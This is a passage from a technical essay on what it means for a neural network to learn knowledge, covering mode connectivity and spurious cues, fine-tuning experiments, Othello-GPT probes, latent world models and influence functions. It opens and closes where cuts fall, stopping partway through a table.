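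But this theorem shows that different mechanisms rule out a straight path, which is the converse of the conjecture that a missing path implies different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues present the theorem as confirming the conjecture in the simplified setting, but that would require a proof that networks relying on the same attribute can always be aligned. Their argument for this compares the average share of active neurons, which can be equal in two networks even if different neurons respond to different inputs. They did find straight paths between small networks trained on the same attribute, so the conjecture has some experimental support in this setting.

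Later work on network width gives a reason to doubt the conjecture. According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), earlier studies needed very wide networks to obtain straight paths even with reordering, in one case 32 times the usual width. The paper's own experiments obtained them without reordering, by widening the networks and adjusting how confident their outputs were. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds that, in two-layer networks trained to imitate a fixed teacher, the barrier left after reordering follows a double descent as the networks get wider. It falls, rises and falls again. If two narrow networks have a barrier between them and two wide ones trained on the same data do not, the conjecture implies that the narrow pair learned different invariances. This is possible, but width itself seems a simpler explanation.

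Two other papers bear on the conjecture less directly. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) accepts the link between missing straight paths and different attributes, and derives new theoretical cases in which straight paths fail. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares how many correct predictions networks share and concludes that the ability to interpolate between parameters is "only loosely related to functional similarity". This doesn't refute the conjecture, because shared correct predictions are not the same as shared invariances.

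The account would be hard to refute unless the list of latent variables is fixed in advance. Whenever two apparently similar networks have a barrier between them, a defender can reply that they respond differently to some variable nobody listed.

### Can fine-tuning remove a cue?

The conjecture matters in practice because of fine-tuning, in which engineers continue to train an existing network on new data. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight paths are common between networks that share the early part of their training, and a fine-tuned network shares all of its earlier training with the original. A network that relies on boxes may therefore stay close to that mechanism even after some training on images without boxes.

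Lubana and colleagues tested this by training networks on images with cues and then fine-tuning them on images without them. With a small or medium learning rate (the size of each training step), a straight path usually joined the fine-tuned network to the original, and both responded similarly to the altered images. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared on that path and the network became invariant to the cue. When every original image had a cue, however, even a small learning rate changed the network's mechanism, because the network had learned nothing about the photographs that it could use on images without cues.

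Large learning rates destroy much of what the network learned earlier. So in their main comparison, Lubana and colleagues looked for a way to remove the network's reliance on the cue using only 2,500 clean images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images, some with cues, and then applied several methods of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images had a cue. Its last row shows a network trained only on the clean images.

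| Method | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Retraining the last layer, then the rest | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
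| Training from scratch on clean images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.69 |

Ordinary fine-tuning scores slightly higher than the connectivity-based method on clean images, but the other columns show that it is the worse choice. After ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, the network still relies on the box. Moving the box to a random position lowers its score from 98.4% to 23.6%, while replacing the photograph lowers it only to 83.4%. Yet the network classifies 75.7% of photographs correctly when there is no box, so how much the photograph affects its answers depends on whether a box is present. Unlike a list of invariances, the response function can express this kind of dependence.

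Ordinary fine-tuning did better when the cue had been more common. At the medium rate, the score with a randomised cue rose from 23.6% to 49.6% as the share of cue images increased from 60% to 90%. At the small rate, it stayed between about 15% and 18%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore appears to change the mechanism in some cases, but it did not remove the dependence on the cue in any of them.

Connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the usual loss. If D_C is the data with cues, D_NC the clean data, θ_C the original network and K the number of categories, it minimises

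L(f(D_NC; θ)) + L_B + L_I / K.

The first term rewards correct answers on the clean images. The second, the barrier loss, is

L_B = E_t |1 − L(f(D_C; (1 − t)θ + tθ_C))|.

This term pushes the loss along the straight line back to the original network up to about 1, with most weight on the middle of the line. Without this target, training could raise the loss forever, because it has no upper limit. The third term, the invariance loss, averages the representation h(x) within each category, separately for images with and without cues, and sums the squared distances between the two averages over all categories. Because it compares averages, it doesn't require the same photograph with and without a box.

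The method works well on CIFAR-10. The three scores that should be equal are within 2.6 points of each other, and the score with a replaced photograph is close to chance. Training from scratch also produces an invariant network, but that network classifies fewer than half of the clean photographs correctly.

It is less clear how much this supports the conjecture, because the invariance loss trains the network directly for the desired result. Lubana and colleagues tested what each loss term contributes by running the method without it. With 70% cue data, the full method scored 8.6% on CIFAR-10 images with a replaced photograph. Removing the barrier loss raised this only to 18.6%, compared with 78.6% for ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, so the invariance loss alone produced most of the reduction. On CIFAR-100, removing the barrier loss raised the corresponding score from 21.2% to 88.9%,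 so the barrier loss was essential there.

On Dominoes with 70% cue data, removing the invariance loss left a network that got 74.6% of photographs right without a garment but only 28.2% right with the correct garment beside them. It had learned to treat the correct garment as evidence against the correct answer. This rule differs from the original but still depends on the cue, so the intervention on the cue is missing from I(θ) under both rules. The network also no longer fits the cue data, because it gets so many cue images wrong, and the conjecture only covers pairs of networks that fit the same data.

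The full method worked much less well on CIFAR-100. A network that ignored the cue would score the same in the first three columns of results below and about 1% in the last.

| Share of training images with a cue | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| 70% | 38.5 | 66.7 | 34.7 | 21.2 |
| 80% | 34.6 | 69.3 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
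| 90% | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

With 90% cue data, a correct box raises the network's score by 44 points. When the box indicates the wrong category, the network chooses that category for 46% of images. The figure is 57.9% after ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, so the method reduced dependence on the cue only modestly. It is 19.6% after retraining the last layer and then the rest, although that network also classifies clean photographs less accurately. The caption to these results describes the method's representations as "completely invariant" to the presence of cues. That description is fair for CIFAR-10 with 60% cue data, but inconsistent with the CIFAR-100 scores.

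### Language models that differ only in their random seed

The cues in these experiments are artificial, and Lubana and colleagues chose which networks would learn them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar pattern without planting any cues. They studied copies of BERT, a language model, that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer.

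In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not. A model that only checks for shared words would accept both. Juneja and colleagues used pairs of this kind from a diagnostic set called HANS, taking only those in which the second sentence does not follow from the first.

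They measured the barriers between all pairs of 100 fine-tuned models and found two clusters, with generally low barriers within each cluster and higher barriers between them. Average accuracy on ordinary test data was almost equal, at 84.4% in the larger cluster and 83.9% in the smaller one, which had twelve members. On the HANS pairs, it was 30.1% in the larger cluster and 9.6% in the smaller. The models in the smaller cluster are nearly invariant to changes in sentence structure that keep the same words. Those in the larger cluster are more sensitive to structure, though 30% is still a poor score. They also did worse than the smaller cluster on HANS pairs designed to catch a different shortcut, which is to accept any grammatical unit of the first sentence as a consequence of it. So the clusters seem to have different weaknesses.

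Juneja and colleagues also joined models from different clusters by curved paths along which the loss stayed nearly constant on the ordinary data but rose and fell on HANS. This matches what Lubana and colleagues saw on their quadratic paths. Matching the neurons did not explain the barriers, although Juneja and colleagues accept that they may have missed a suitable order.

The evidence from their other two tasks is weaker. Among 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions, the clusters differed by only about one point on the diagnostic set (43.6 against 42.4 on a 100-point scale) and were easier to tell apart by their scores on ordinary data. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the diagnostic set may not measure what separates these clusters. In a test of grammatical judgement, one model out of 48 accounted for all the substantial barriers. That model also did best on sentences from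 unfamiliar sources, but a single model is weak evidence.

Longer training did not generally move models out of the worse cluster. In the duplicate-question task, models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly there. An engineer might therefore be able to predict a model's shortcut before training ends.

### Does the outcome of fine-tuning depend on chance?

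A training process is path dependent if details that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the data, affect what the trained network does. BERT's fine-tuning on the sentence task appears to be path dependent. Robert Kirk argues in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, that the same is probably true of much larger language models.

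His argument depends on how long a model trains before fine-tuning begins. BERT's training stopped well before its loss levelled off, and its fine-tuned copies often have barriers between them. RoBERTa has the same design but trained for much longer, and Kirk interprets the evidence as showing that its copies are connected. He also cites a study in which later checkpoints from RoBERTa's initial training were more likely to give connected copies, though he notes that the study trained only one pair of models per experiment. Large language models of the GPT-3 generation were trained on most of their data only once, and their loss was far from levelling off. Kirk infers that they resemble BERT, so different fine-tuning runs would produce different mechanisms and generalise differently. If he is right, developers can't predict from the training procedure alone how a fine-tuned model will behave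 in new circumstances.

Kirk calls the argument speculative, says he wrote it in about two hours, and notes that experiments could test it. Two of its steps look weak. The first treats a straight path as evidence of similar mechanisms, but the linear predictor is a counterexample to that as a general rule. The second assumes that RoBERTa's copies are connected. Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters among the RoBERTa models, but the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERT models. If the conjecture is right, barriers of that size should mean that the RoBERTa models also have different mechanisms, which would make RoBERTa's fine-tuning path dependent despite its longer training. A better test would be to fine-tune many copies from successive checkpoints of one model and compare their responses to controlled changes in the input, instead of inferring their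 mechanisms from barriers.

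## Knowledge as an internal state that mirrors the latent variables

Comparing responses to controlled changes shows what a network does, but very different computations can give the same responses. Suppose a programmer replaces the shape-based classifier with a table that lists the four images of cows and camels with their correct labels. The table gives the same answers and so has the same invariances, but no part of it stands for shape. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a similar lookup table, which can predict every position in noughts and crosses from the list of moves. They think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

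The world-model account therefore requires an internal state that corresponds to the latent variables. The best argument for this requirement is about untested cases, since an experimenter sees the network's answers to only a few of the possible combinations of latent values. If the network first computes the animal's shape and then bases its answer on that, there is some reason to expect correct answers to the rest. Correct answers alone give less reason, because a lookup table containing only the tested cases would also produce them. An internal state can also serve several tasks, and an engineer who finds it can change it and predict the effect.

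*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the argument with an animal that calls out legal moves in someone's game of Othello. The player then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. The seeds are direct evidence that the animal keeps track of the board. It is natural to conclude that the animal also bases its calls on this record, but the seeds don't show that directly, because it might lay them out and never look at them.

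### The robot vacuum cleaner

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg begin with a world W, which can be anything that has states. An observation function α turns a state of the world into an input x, and the network f turns x into an output. In their example, W is a living room, α is the camera on a robot vacuum cleaner, and f turns camera images into motor commands. In the cows and camels example, W is the set of latent vectors and α is G_X. In general, α doesn't have to be invertible, and its formula doesn't have to be known.

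The room contains far more detail than the robot needs. A function φ reduces it to a simplified state M, the robot's place on a floor plan. If h(x) is the network's representation of the image, the network contains the world model M when some simple function p satisfies

p(h(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w of the room. The equation describes two routes from the room to the floor plan. On one, a person looks at the room and marks the robot's place on the plan. On the other, the camera takes a picture, the network processes it, and p reads the robot's place from the activations. Both routes have to end at the same point.

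This covers only the first half of the network. In the second half, a function q turns the representation into motor commands, so that f(x) = q(h(x)). The floor plan is causally complete if it is enough to determine those commands, which means that some function u satisfies

q(h(x)) = u(p(h(x))).

The network's output then depends on its input only through M. One could replace the activations with a point on the floor plan and still know what the robot would do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect to find complete models only in networks trained on small artificial tasks, never in a system like ChatGPT. Their weaker condition, "causal", requires M to determine only some chosen aspect of the output, such as the robot's overall motion. They also accept approximate equality, so a network can satisfy the definition while relying partly on other rules.

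### Ruling out trivial world models

Without further restrictions, every network would contain a world model, because one could apply any function p to the activations and define φ as the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require p and φ to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Usually p is linear and φ is something a person can describe or judge quickly. A complicated p might also do the important computation itself, in which case its success would be weak evidence about the network.

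A world model counts as "learned" if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so finding geography in a language model's activations is not enough to show that training put it there. Floris Takens's theorem about systems that change over time provides another example. If n numbers describe the state of such a system and an observer records one measurement at each step, then 2n + 1 successive measurements usually contain a smooth copy of the entire state. A network that receives such a sequence can contain the copy without having computed anything. One check is to replace h with a random function and see whether an equally simple p still works.

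A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function could read M from the output. Finding the mood of a review represented inside a network is unsurprising if the network's task is to report that mood.

Under this condition, neither shape nor background gives the shape-based cow and camel classifier a world model that is both emergent and causal, even though this is the classifier that has learned the task. Its representation of shape is not emergent, because it outputs the animal's shape. If it also represents the background, that representation is emergent but has no effect on the output. Emergence seems to test whether a finding is interesting, so a definition of knowledge should probably leave it out.

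The causal condition matters more. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate it with a network that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron does not determine the next character, so the model is causal but incomplete. (A later paper questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction.)

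A world model is "local" if it works only for some states of the world. A language model might track the objects in one kind of story but have no similar model for other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose systems.

### Reading a board from a network that saw only moves

The usual choice of p is a linear probe, which *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes as a supervised method for finding directions in a network's activations that correspond to given classes. The experimenter records h(x) for many inputs whose latent variables are known, leaves the network as it is, and trains a matrix of weights V so that

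p(h) = softmax(Vh)

gives the right class the highest probability. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities.) The probe can only add up activations with different weights, so it has little capacity to compute anything itself.

The best-known use of probes in this debate, from 2022 and 2023, involves the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The list of moves determines the position, but working out the position requires tracking every colour change.

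In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, in order, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93.29% before. To test whether it had memorised games, they retrained it, leaving out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

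Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, so they concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the much lower error on Othello-GPT must come mostly from its training.

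*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed the worry by changing what the probes predicted. Its linear probes were trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common state of the square at that point in a game | 61.8% |
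| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The two linear probes differ so much because a disc's colour depends on both who is to move and whether the disc belongs to that player. We can code the player to move as +1 for black and −1 for white, and a disc as +1 if it belongs to that player and −1 if not. The disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers, which no weighted sum of them can equal.

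Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses this representation by changing it. They added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer, as if one disc had the other colour, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves in the altered position. The change reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, from 2.72 to 0.10. The more complicated editing method of Li, Hopkins and colleagues left 0.12. When Nanda and colleagues erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

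Othello-GPT is thus a good example of a causal world model, and most of it is learned, except for whether a square is empty, which a linear function can read from the list of moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures the contribution of the rest by comparing the probes with a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe for black and white scores below this baseline, so its accuracy shows only that the network tracks where players have put discs. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

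The model is not complete, however. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its board and then uses it to choose legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move the network sometimes reached the right moves at an earlier layer than the right board, and more often towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the network's board in endgames still changed its predictions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both its board and some shortcuts. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that Othello models do not rely on the board when they learn new tasks.

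### When training should recover the latent variables

The Othello experiments show that a network can acquire a world model but not when to expect one. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a theoretical answer. They assume an invertible process x = G_X(z) and define learning a world model as recovering z from x. A representation h learns the world model up to a set of transformations if some T in that set satisfies

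h(x) = T(z)

for every latent vector z that can occur. The set has to be small, because a scrambled code that happened to be invertible would otherwise count as recovery.

Observations alone generally cannot single out the true latent variables, so Zhang and colleagues add the assumption that networks prefer simple functions. They code every variable as +1 or −1 and write functions as sums of products. For example, the larger of z₁ and z₂ is

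½ + ½z₁ + ½z₂ − ½z₁z₂.

The degree of a function is the number of variables in its longest product, which is two here. If a network first computes a representation and then an answer, its complexity is the sum of the degrees of the two stages.

For a single task, computing a representation first never lowers the cost, so the theory gives no reason to expect a network that only has to tell cows from camels to recover the background. But many tasks can share one representation, which lowers the overall cost once the total saving over all tasks exceeds d², where d is the number of latent variables. The tasks also need some structure, because if they were drawn uniformly from all possible functions, every invertible recoding of the latent variables would have the same average cost.

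The main theorem also assumes a slight preference for simple tasks. To create each task, one picks a degree k from 1 to d, each with nonzero probability, and then a random function of the latent variables with degree at most k. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the simplest representation that solves them all consists of the true latent variables, possibly reordered and with some signs reversed.

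The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Training has to find the simplest solution exactly and solve every task without error. Every combination of latent values has to occur, which rules out data in which cows appear only on grass. Some tasks also have to be of degree 1, meaning that the answer is one of the latent variables or its negative. With enough tasks, every latent variable therefore appears among the outputs, so the recovered model would not be emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

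Zhang and colleagues conjecture that they could often drop the tasks of degree 1, but they give a case with three variables where they could not. Without those tasks, a representation that follows the recoding

(z₁, z₂, z₃) → (z₁, z₁z₂, z₁z₃)

can be as cheap as the true latent variables. They expect such cases to be rare when there are more variables. Still, the two ways of describing an Othello board are related in just this way. If z₁ is the player to move and z₂ and z₃ are the colours of two discs, the products state whether each disc belongs to that player. A person would probably list colours as the latent variables, and Othello-GPT represents the products.

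Another theorem concerns the benefits of a world model. Suppose the training data contain only latent vectors in which at most r of the d variables equal −1, while the test data contain all latent vectors. For certain complex tasks that the latent variables make much simpler, every lowest-degree solution computed directly from the input has a mean squared error above 1 on the test data. This is worse than always answering 0, which gives an error of exactly 1 because the correct answers are all +1 or −1. A network that computes its answer from the true latent variables makes no errors. This is a good argument for wanting a world model, but it assumes that the network already has one, and the main theorem does not guarantee that training on such restricted data will produce one.

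Zhang and colleagues also prove that an unsuitable architecture can prevent recovery, and their two experiments build on this result. In the first, they trained networks to fit polynomials between −1 and 1 and tested them between −2 and 2. Standard networks use piecewise linear activation functions and extrapolate curves badly. Replacing half of these functions with x and x² reduced the error. In the second, a transformer saw three frames of a falling ball or of two colliding balls and predicted the next 29. The same change reduced the error when the test balls were larger and faster than those in training. Both experiments measured only prediction error, not whether the activations matched the latent variables, so the results support the claim about architecture but do not test the main theorem.

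### A state that also changes correctly

A floor plan with the robot's current position is less useful if the robot can't predict where it will be after turning left. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave actions out of their definition. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, include them. Their subject is a type of system that encodes what it observes and then predicts how the encoded state will change under each action. If e(s) is the encoding of the environment's state s, F(s, a) is the state that follows after action a, and D is the system's own prediction rule, then the system is faithful when it satisfies two conditions:

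- different states have different encodings, so that e(s) determines s;
- D(e(s), a) = e(F(s, a)) for every state and action.

The second condition means that predicting from the encoding gives the same result as taking the action and encoding what happens.

To measure it, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had each system predict many steps ahead without new observations and compared its predictions with the encoding of what actually happened. Their score, latent rollout consistency, is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for predictions no better than the average. They tested the first condition with nonlinear probes.

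They studied three systems on simple simulated tasks. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn partly from the task's reward, while LeWM learns only to predict its own encodings and plans its actions afterwards. These are some of the results for CartPole, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The last column shows the probe's error in reading velocities, as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers.

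| System and input | Consistency after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 2.28% |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 1.18% |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 | 1.81% |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 0.73% |
| LeWM, one image plus velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 | 1.28% |

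Given an image and the velocities, TD-MPC2 performs the task about as well as with the true state, and a probe can read the velocities from its encoding almost perfectly. Yet its predictions are nearly worthless after 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. LeWM predicts far better from the same input but fails the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the reward-trained systems may have learned task-specific shortcuts, or may store predictive information in the parts that choose actions. LeWM has no such parts, and it would need accurate predictions over more than 30 steps to plan the whole swing.

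An accurate probe can also coexist with bad predictions because a probe of the current state can't detect a fault in the rule for predicting the next one. In a separate test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the exact state of the cart and pole but added noise to its predictions. The reward fell as the noise increased, while probes continued to read the state perfectly.

Another of their experiments bears on the theory of Zhang and colleagues. Before training LeWM on the true state, they passed that state through up to three layers of fixed, invertible scrambling. This lost no information, but LeWM solved the task only with one layer or none. Invertibility was enough for the theorem because it also assumed an ideal learner, whereas real training had trouble even with a state of five numbers.

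Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude in their abstract that none of the systems solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This fits the systems that learned from images, but LeWM with the true state came close to an exception on CartPole. In their discussion, they more cautiously present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, not as evidence about all such systems.

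### Encoding a latent variable without using it

The world-model account and the invariance account agree in one direction. Suppose that a network's output depends on x only through h(x), and that h(x) depends only on the first latent variable. Then there are functions q and c for which

f(G_X(z)) = q(h(G_X(z))) = q(c(z₁)).

No other latent variable appears on the right-hand side, so changing z₂, z₃ and the rest, alone or together, cannot change the output. The network is therefore invariant to A₂, …, Aₘ, which all belong to I(θ). A₁ may belong to I(θ) too, because q could give the same answer for every value of z₁. A causally complete world model that contains only z₁ leads to the same conclusion, but a merely causal one guarantees it only for the chosen aspect of the output.

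The premise has to hold for every latent vector, including those missing from the data. In the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, shape and background always go together, so a representation of the background alone is also a function of shape on those photographs. A probe trained to read shape from it would make no errors on them. The experimenter would need a photograph that breaks the pairing, such as a cow on sand, to discover that the representation encodes only the background.

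The reverse inference fails, because a network's output can be invariant to a variable that the network encodes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a representation with two parts. The first contains a world model, but the rest of the network uses only the second. For the cows and camels, let h(x) = (z₁, z₂) and let the output be the first coordinate. A probe can recover the background perfectly from h(x), but the output never depends on it. The networks in *SpurAudio* also encoded background noise, but with a suitable final stage their output depended little on it.

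Sensitivity doesn't guarantee a readable copy either. The table compares four networks on four equally common images, where a blind guess about the background is right half the time.

| What h(x) contains | Output | Can a probe read the background from h(x)? | Invariant to background? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | No | Yes |
| Shape and background | Shape | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the image is a camel on sand | "Camel" only for a camel on sand | Partly, with 75% accuracy | No |
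| Shape and background | "Camel" only for a camel on sand | Yes | No |

The first network fails Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's first condition because its representation has lost the background, while the second network satisfies it. Under their strict definition, a representation is defective if it is invariant to any part of the state, and only the later stages of the network may ignore anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead let φ leave out whatever the researcher considers irrelevant.

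An experimenter can tell the second network from the fourth without new photographs by changing the background coordinate of h(x). The experimenter can change it directly, as in the Othello experiments, or copy its value from another image, which is called an interchange intervention. Either change will alter the fourth network's output for a camel but never the second network's.

I(θ) is the same for the first two networks, which give the same answers to every image. But they differ in how much retraining they would need to name the ground. An engineer would only have to retrain the last stage of the second network, while the first would have to learn to detect the ground from scratch.

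## Knowledge as what training on a changed world would have altered

The invariance and world-model accounts concern a finished network, while the third concerns how the network would have turned out if the world behind its training data had been different.

The best argument for this definition comes from facts that never vary. Suppose a network learns to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of fish, and all the dogs have two eyes. If an experimenter edited a third eye into a photograph, the network would probably still answer "dog", so under the invariance account we could conclude only that it ignores the number of eyes. A probe isn't much help either, because it learns to distinguish the values of a latent variable, and this one has a single value in the data. The experimenter could train the probe on edited photographs, but its success would show only that the network can detect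 a third eye, which doesn't establish that it has learned that dogs have two.

Yet the fact that dogs have two eyes did affect training. If all dogs had three eyes, the photographs would have been different, and training would have produced different parameters. According to the third account, the network's knowledge that dogs have two eyes lies in the parameters that would have differed.

The same reasoning covers single facts such as the name of the British prime minister, which I(θ) can't record. It also distinguishes between what a network learned from its data and what an engineer built in. A network designed to ignore the order of a set's members would ignore it whatever data it was trained on, so it didn't learn this invariance as a fact about the world.

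### From the world to the parameters

The account comes from an informal proposal, whose author presents it as a set of hypotheses that may be quite wrong. The author thinks "What is knowledge?" is a bad question because no rigorous definition is likely to fit all our intuitions about the word. The author instead starts from systems that clearly know something and asks what process gave them that knowledge.

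A world Ω yields a dataset X(Ω). Training starts from random parameters θ₀ and ends, after a long time, at θ∞(θ₀; X(Ω)). Before training, the parameters depend only on θ₀. By the end they should depend mostly on the data, although some influence of the starting point may remain. If Ω′ is the world with three-eyed dogs, the quantity of interest is

Δθ = θ∞(θ₀; X(Ω′)) − θ∞(θ₀; X(Ω)).

The intervention happens before anyone takes a photograph, and the photography and training then run as before. How much it changes a photograph depends on the breed and the camera angle, and photographs of fish stay the same. If someone had instead edited 4,000 photographs to add a third eye, the network would have learned something about the dataset, but it is less clear that it would have learned anything about the world.

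The first hypothesis is that structured, localised changes in the data cause localised changes in the final parameters. The second is that the more an example changes a parameter during training, the more a change to that example would have altered the parameter's final value, so one can find the affected parameters without retraining. If both are right, researchers might be able to find the parameters that hold the same knowledge in two different models by matching the models' update patterns. The author hopes eventually to find where an AI system holds its knowledge of human values, so that engineers can direct the system to act on that knowledge.

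The difference Δθ is almost never exactly zero, because changing a few pixels changes the updates, which slightly changes most of the parameters. The account therefore needs a threshold for what counts as a difference. Parameters can also differ for reasons unrelated to the number of eyes, such as the order of the neurons or the random seed, so an experimenter would need a baseline, such as the difference produced by replacing the photographs with photographs of other ordinary dogs.

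Comparing the two trained networks' predictions instead of their parameters would avoid the problem of reordered neurons. But both networks would probably label ordinary dogs and fish correctly, so the comparison might find no knowledge of eyes. That may be the right result if knowledge has to be something the network can use, but it gives up much of what made the example attractive.

### A test on handwritten digits

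The author tested the second hypothesis on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs (one per pixel), 100 hidden neurons and two outputs, and learned to separate 1s and 7s from 6s and 8s. During the second half of this training, the author summed the absolute changes to each parameter, separately for updates from 1s and 7s (a) and updates from 6s and 8s (b). The ratio a/(a + b) is the fraction of the parameter's total absolute change that came from 1s and 7s.

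The author then made four copies of the network and continued training them on different data.

| Copy | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1s only | 6s and 8s |
| 2 | 7s only | 6s and 8s |
| 3 | 1s and 7s | 6s only |
| 4 | 1s and 7s | 8s only |

For each parameter, c is the absolute difference between its final values in copies 1 and 2, and d is the same difference for copies 3 and 4. The ratio c/(c + d) is high if the parameter depends more on whether the network was trained on 1s or 7s than on whether it was trained on 6s or 8s. The hypothesis predicts that this ratio rises with a/(a + b).

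The two ratios were loosely related, with the first explaining 17% of the variance in the second for biases and 28% for weights. The activation function was log(1 + eˣ), a smooth relative of the piecewise linear functions that many networks use. With sigmoid activations, which level off at both ends, the author found no such relationship and had no explanation for its absence.

The result shows that past updates can carry some information about later differences between training runs. But it is weak evidence about knowledge, because much of the correlation could come from where the ink is in the images. In the first layer, the update to a weight is proportional to the brightness of its pixel. Weights from pixels that are bright in 1s and 7s will therefore respond more to those digits, both in the original training and in the copies. This effect would not explain the failure with sigmoid activations,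 but an experimenter would have to rule it out.

The 78,600 weights are also far from independent. The author saw them form clusters, apparently one for each hidden neuron, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of points on the plot. All four copies began from a network that had already seen all four digits, so the experiment compared different continuations of training, whereas the account concerns a world that was different from the start.

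### Estimating the change without retraining

Nobody is going to rewrite the training data of a large language model for a world in which dogs are blue and then train it again. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate how the final parameters would respond to a small change in the training data. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i, and let θ̂ minimise the average loss J(θ) over n examples. If example k receives a little extra weight ε, the new minimum satisfies

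∇J(θ) + ε∇ℓₖ(θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε gives the influence of the example on the parameters:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ̂).

The gradient ∇ℓₖ shows how the example pushes on each parameter, and H, the matrix of second derivatives of J, describes how strongly the rest of the data resist. Replacing example k by an altered version k′ takes away weight 1/n from one and gives it to the other, so

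Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹(∇ℓₖ′ − ∇ℓₖ).

Multiplying by the gradient of a prediction gives the estimated change in that prediction.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and outputs p = 1/(1 + e⁻θ) as the probability that a dog has three eyes. Training on 100 dogs, half of them with three eyes, gives θ̂ = 0 and p = ½. Here H = p(1 − p) = ¼. The gradient is −½ for a dog with three eyes and +½ for a dog with two, so giving one two-eyed dog a third eye changes θ by about −(1/100) × 4 × (−1) = 0.04. The table compares this estimate, multiplied by the number of altered dogs, with the result of retraining.

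| Two-eyed dogs given a third eye | θ after retraining | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
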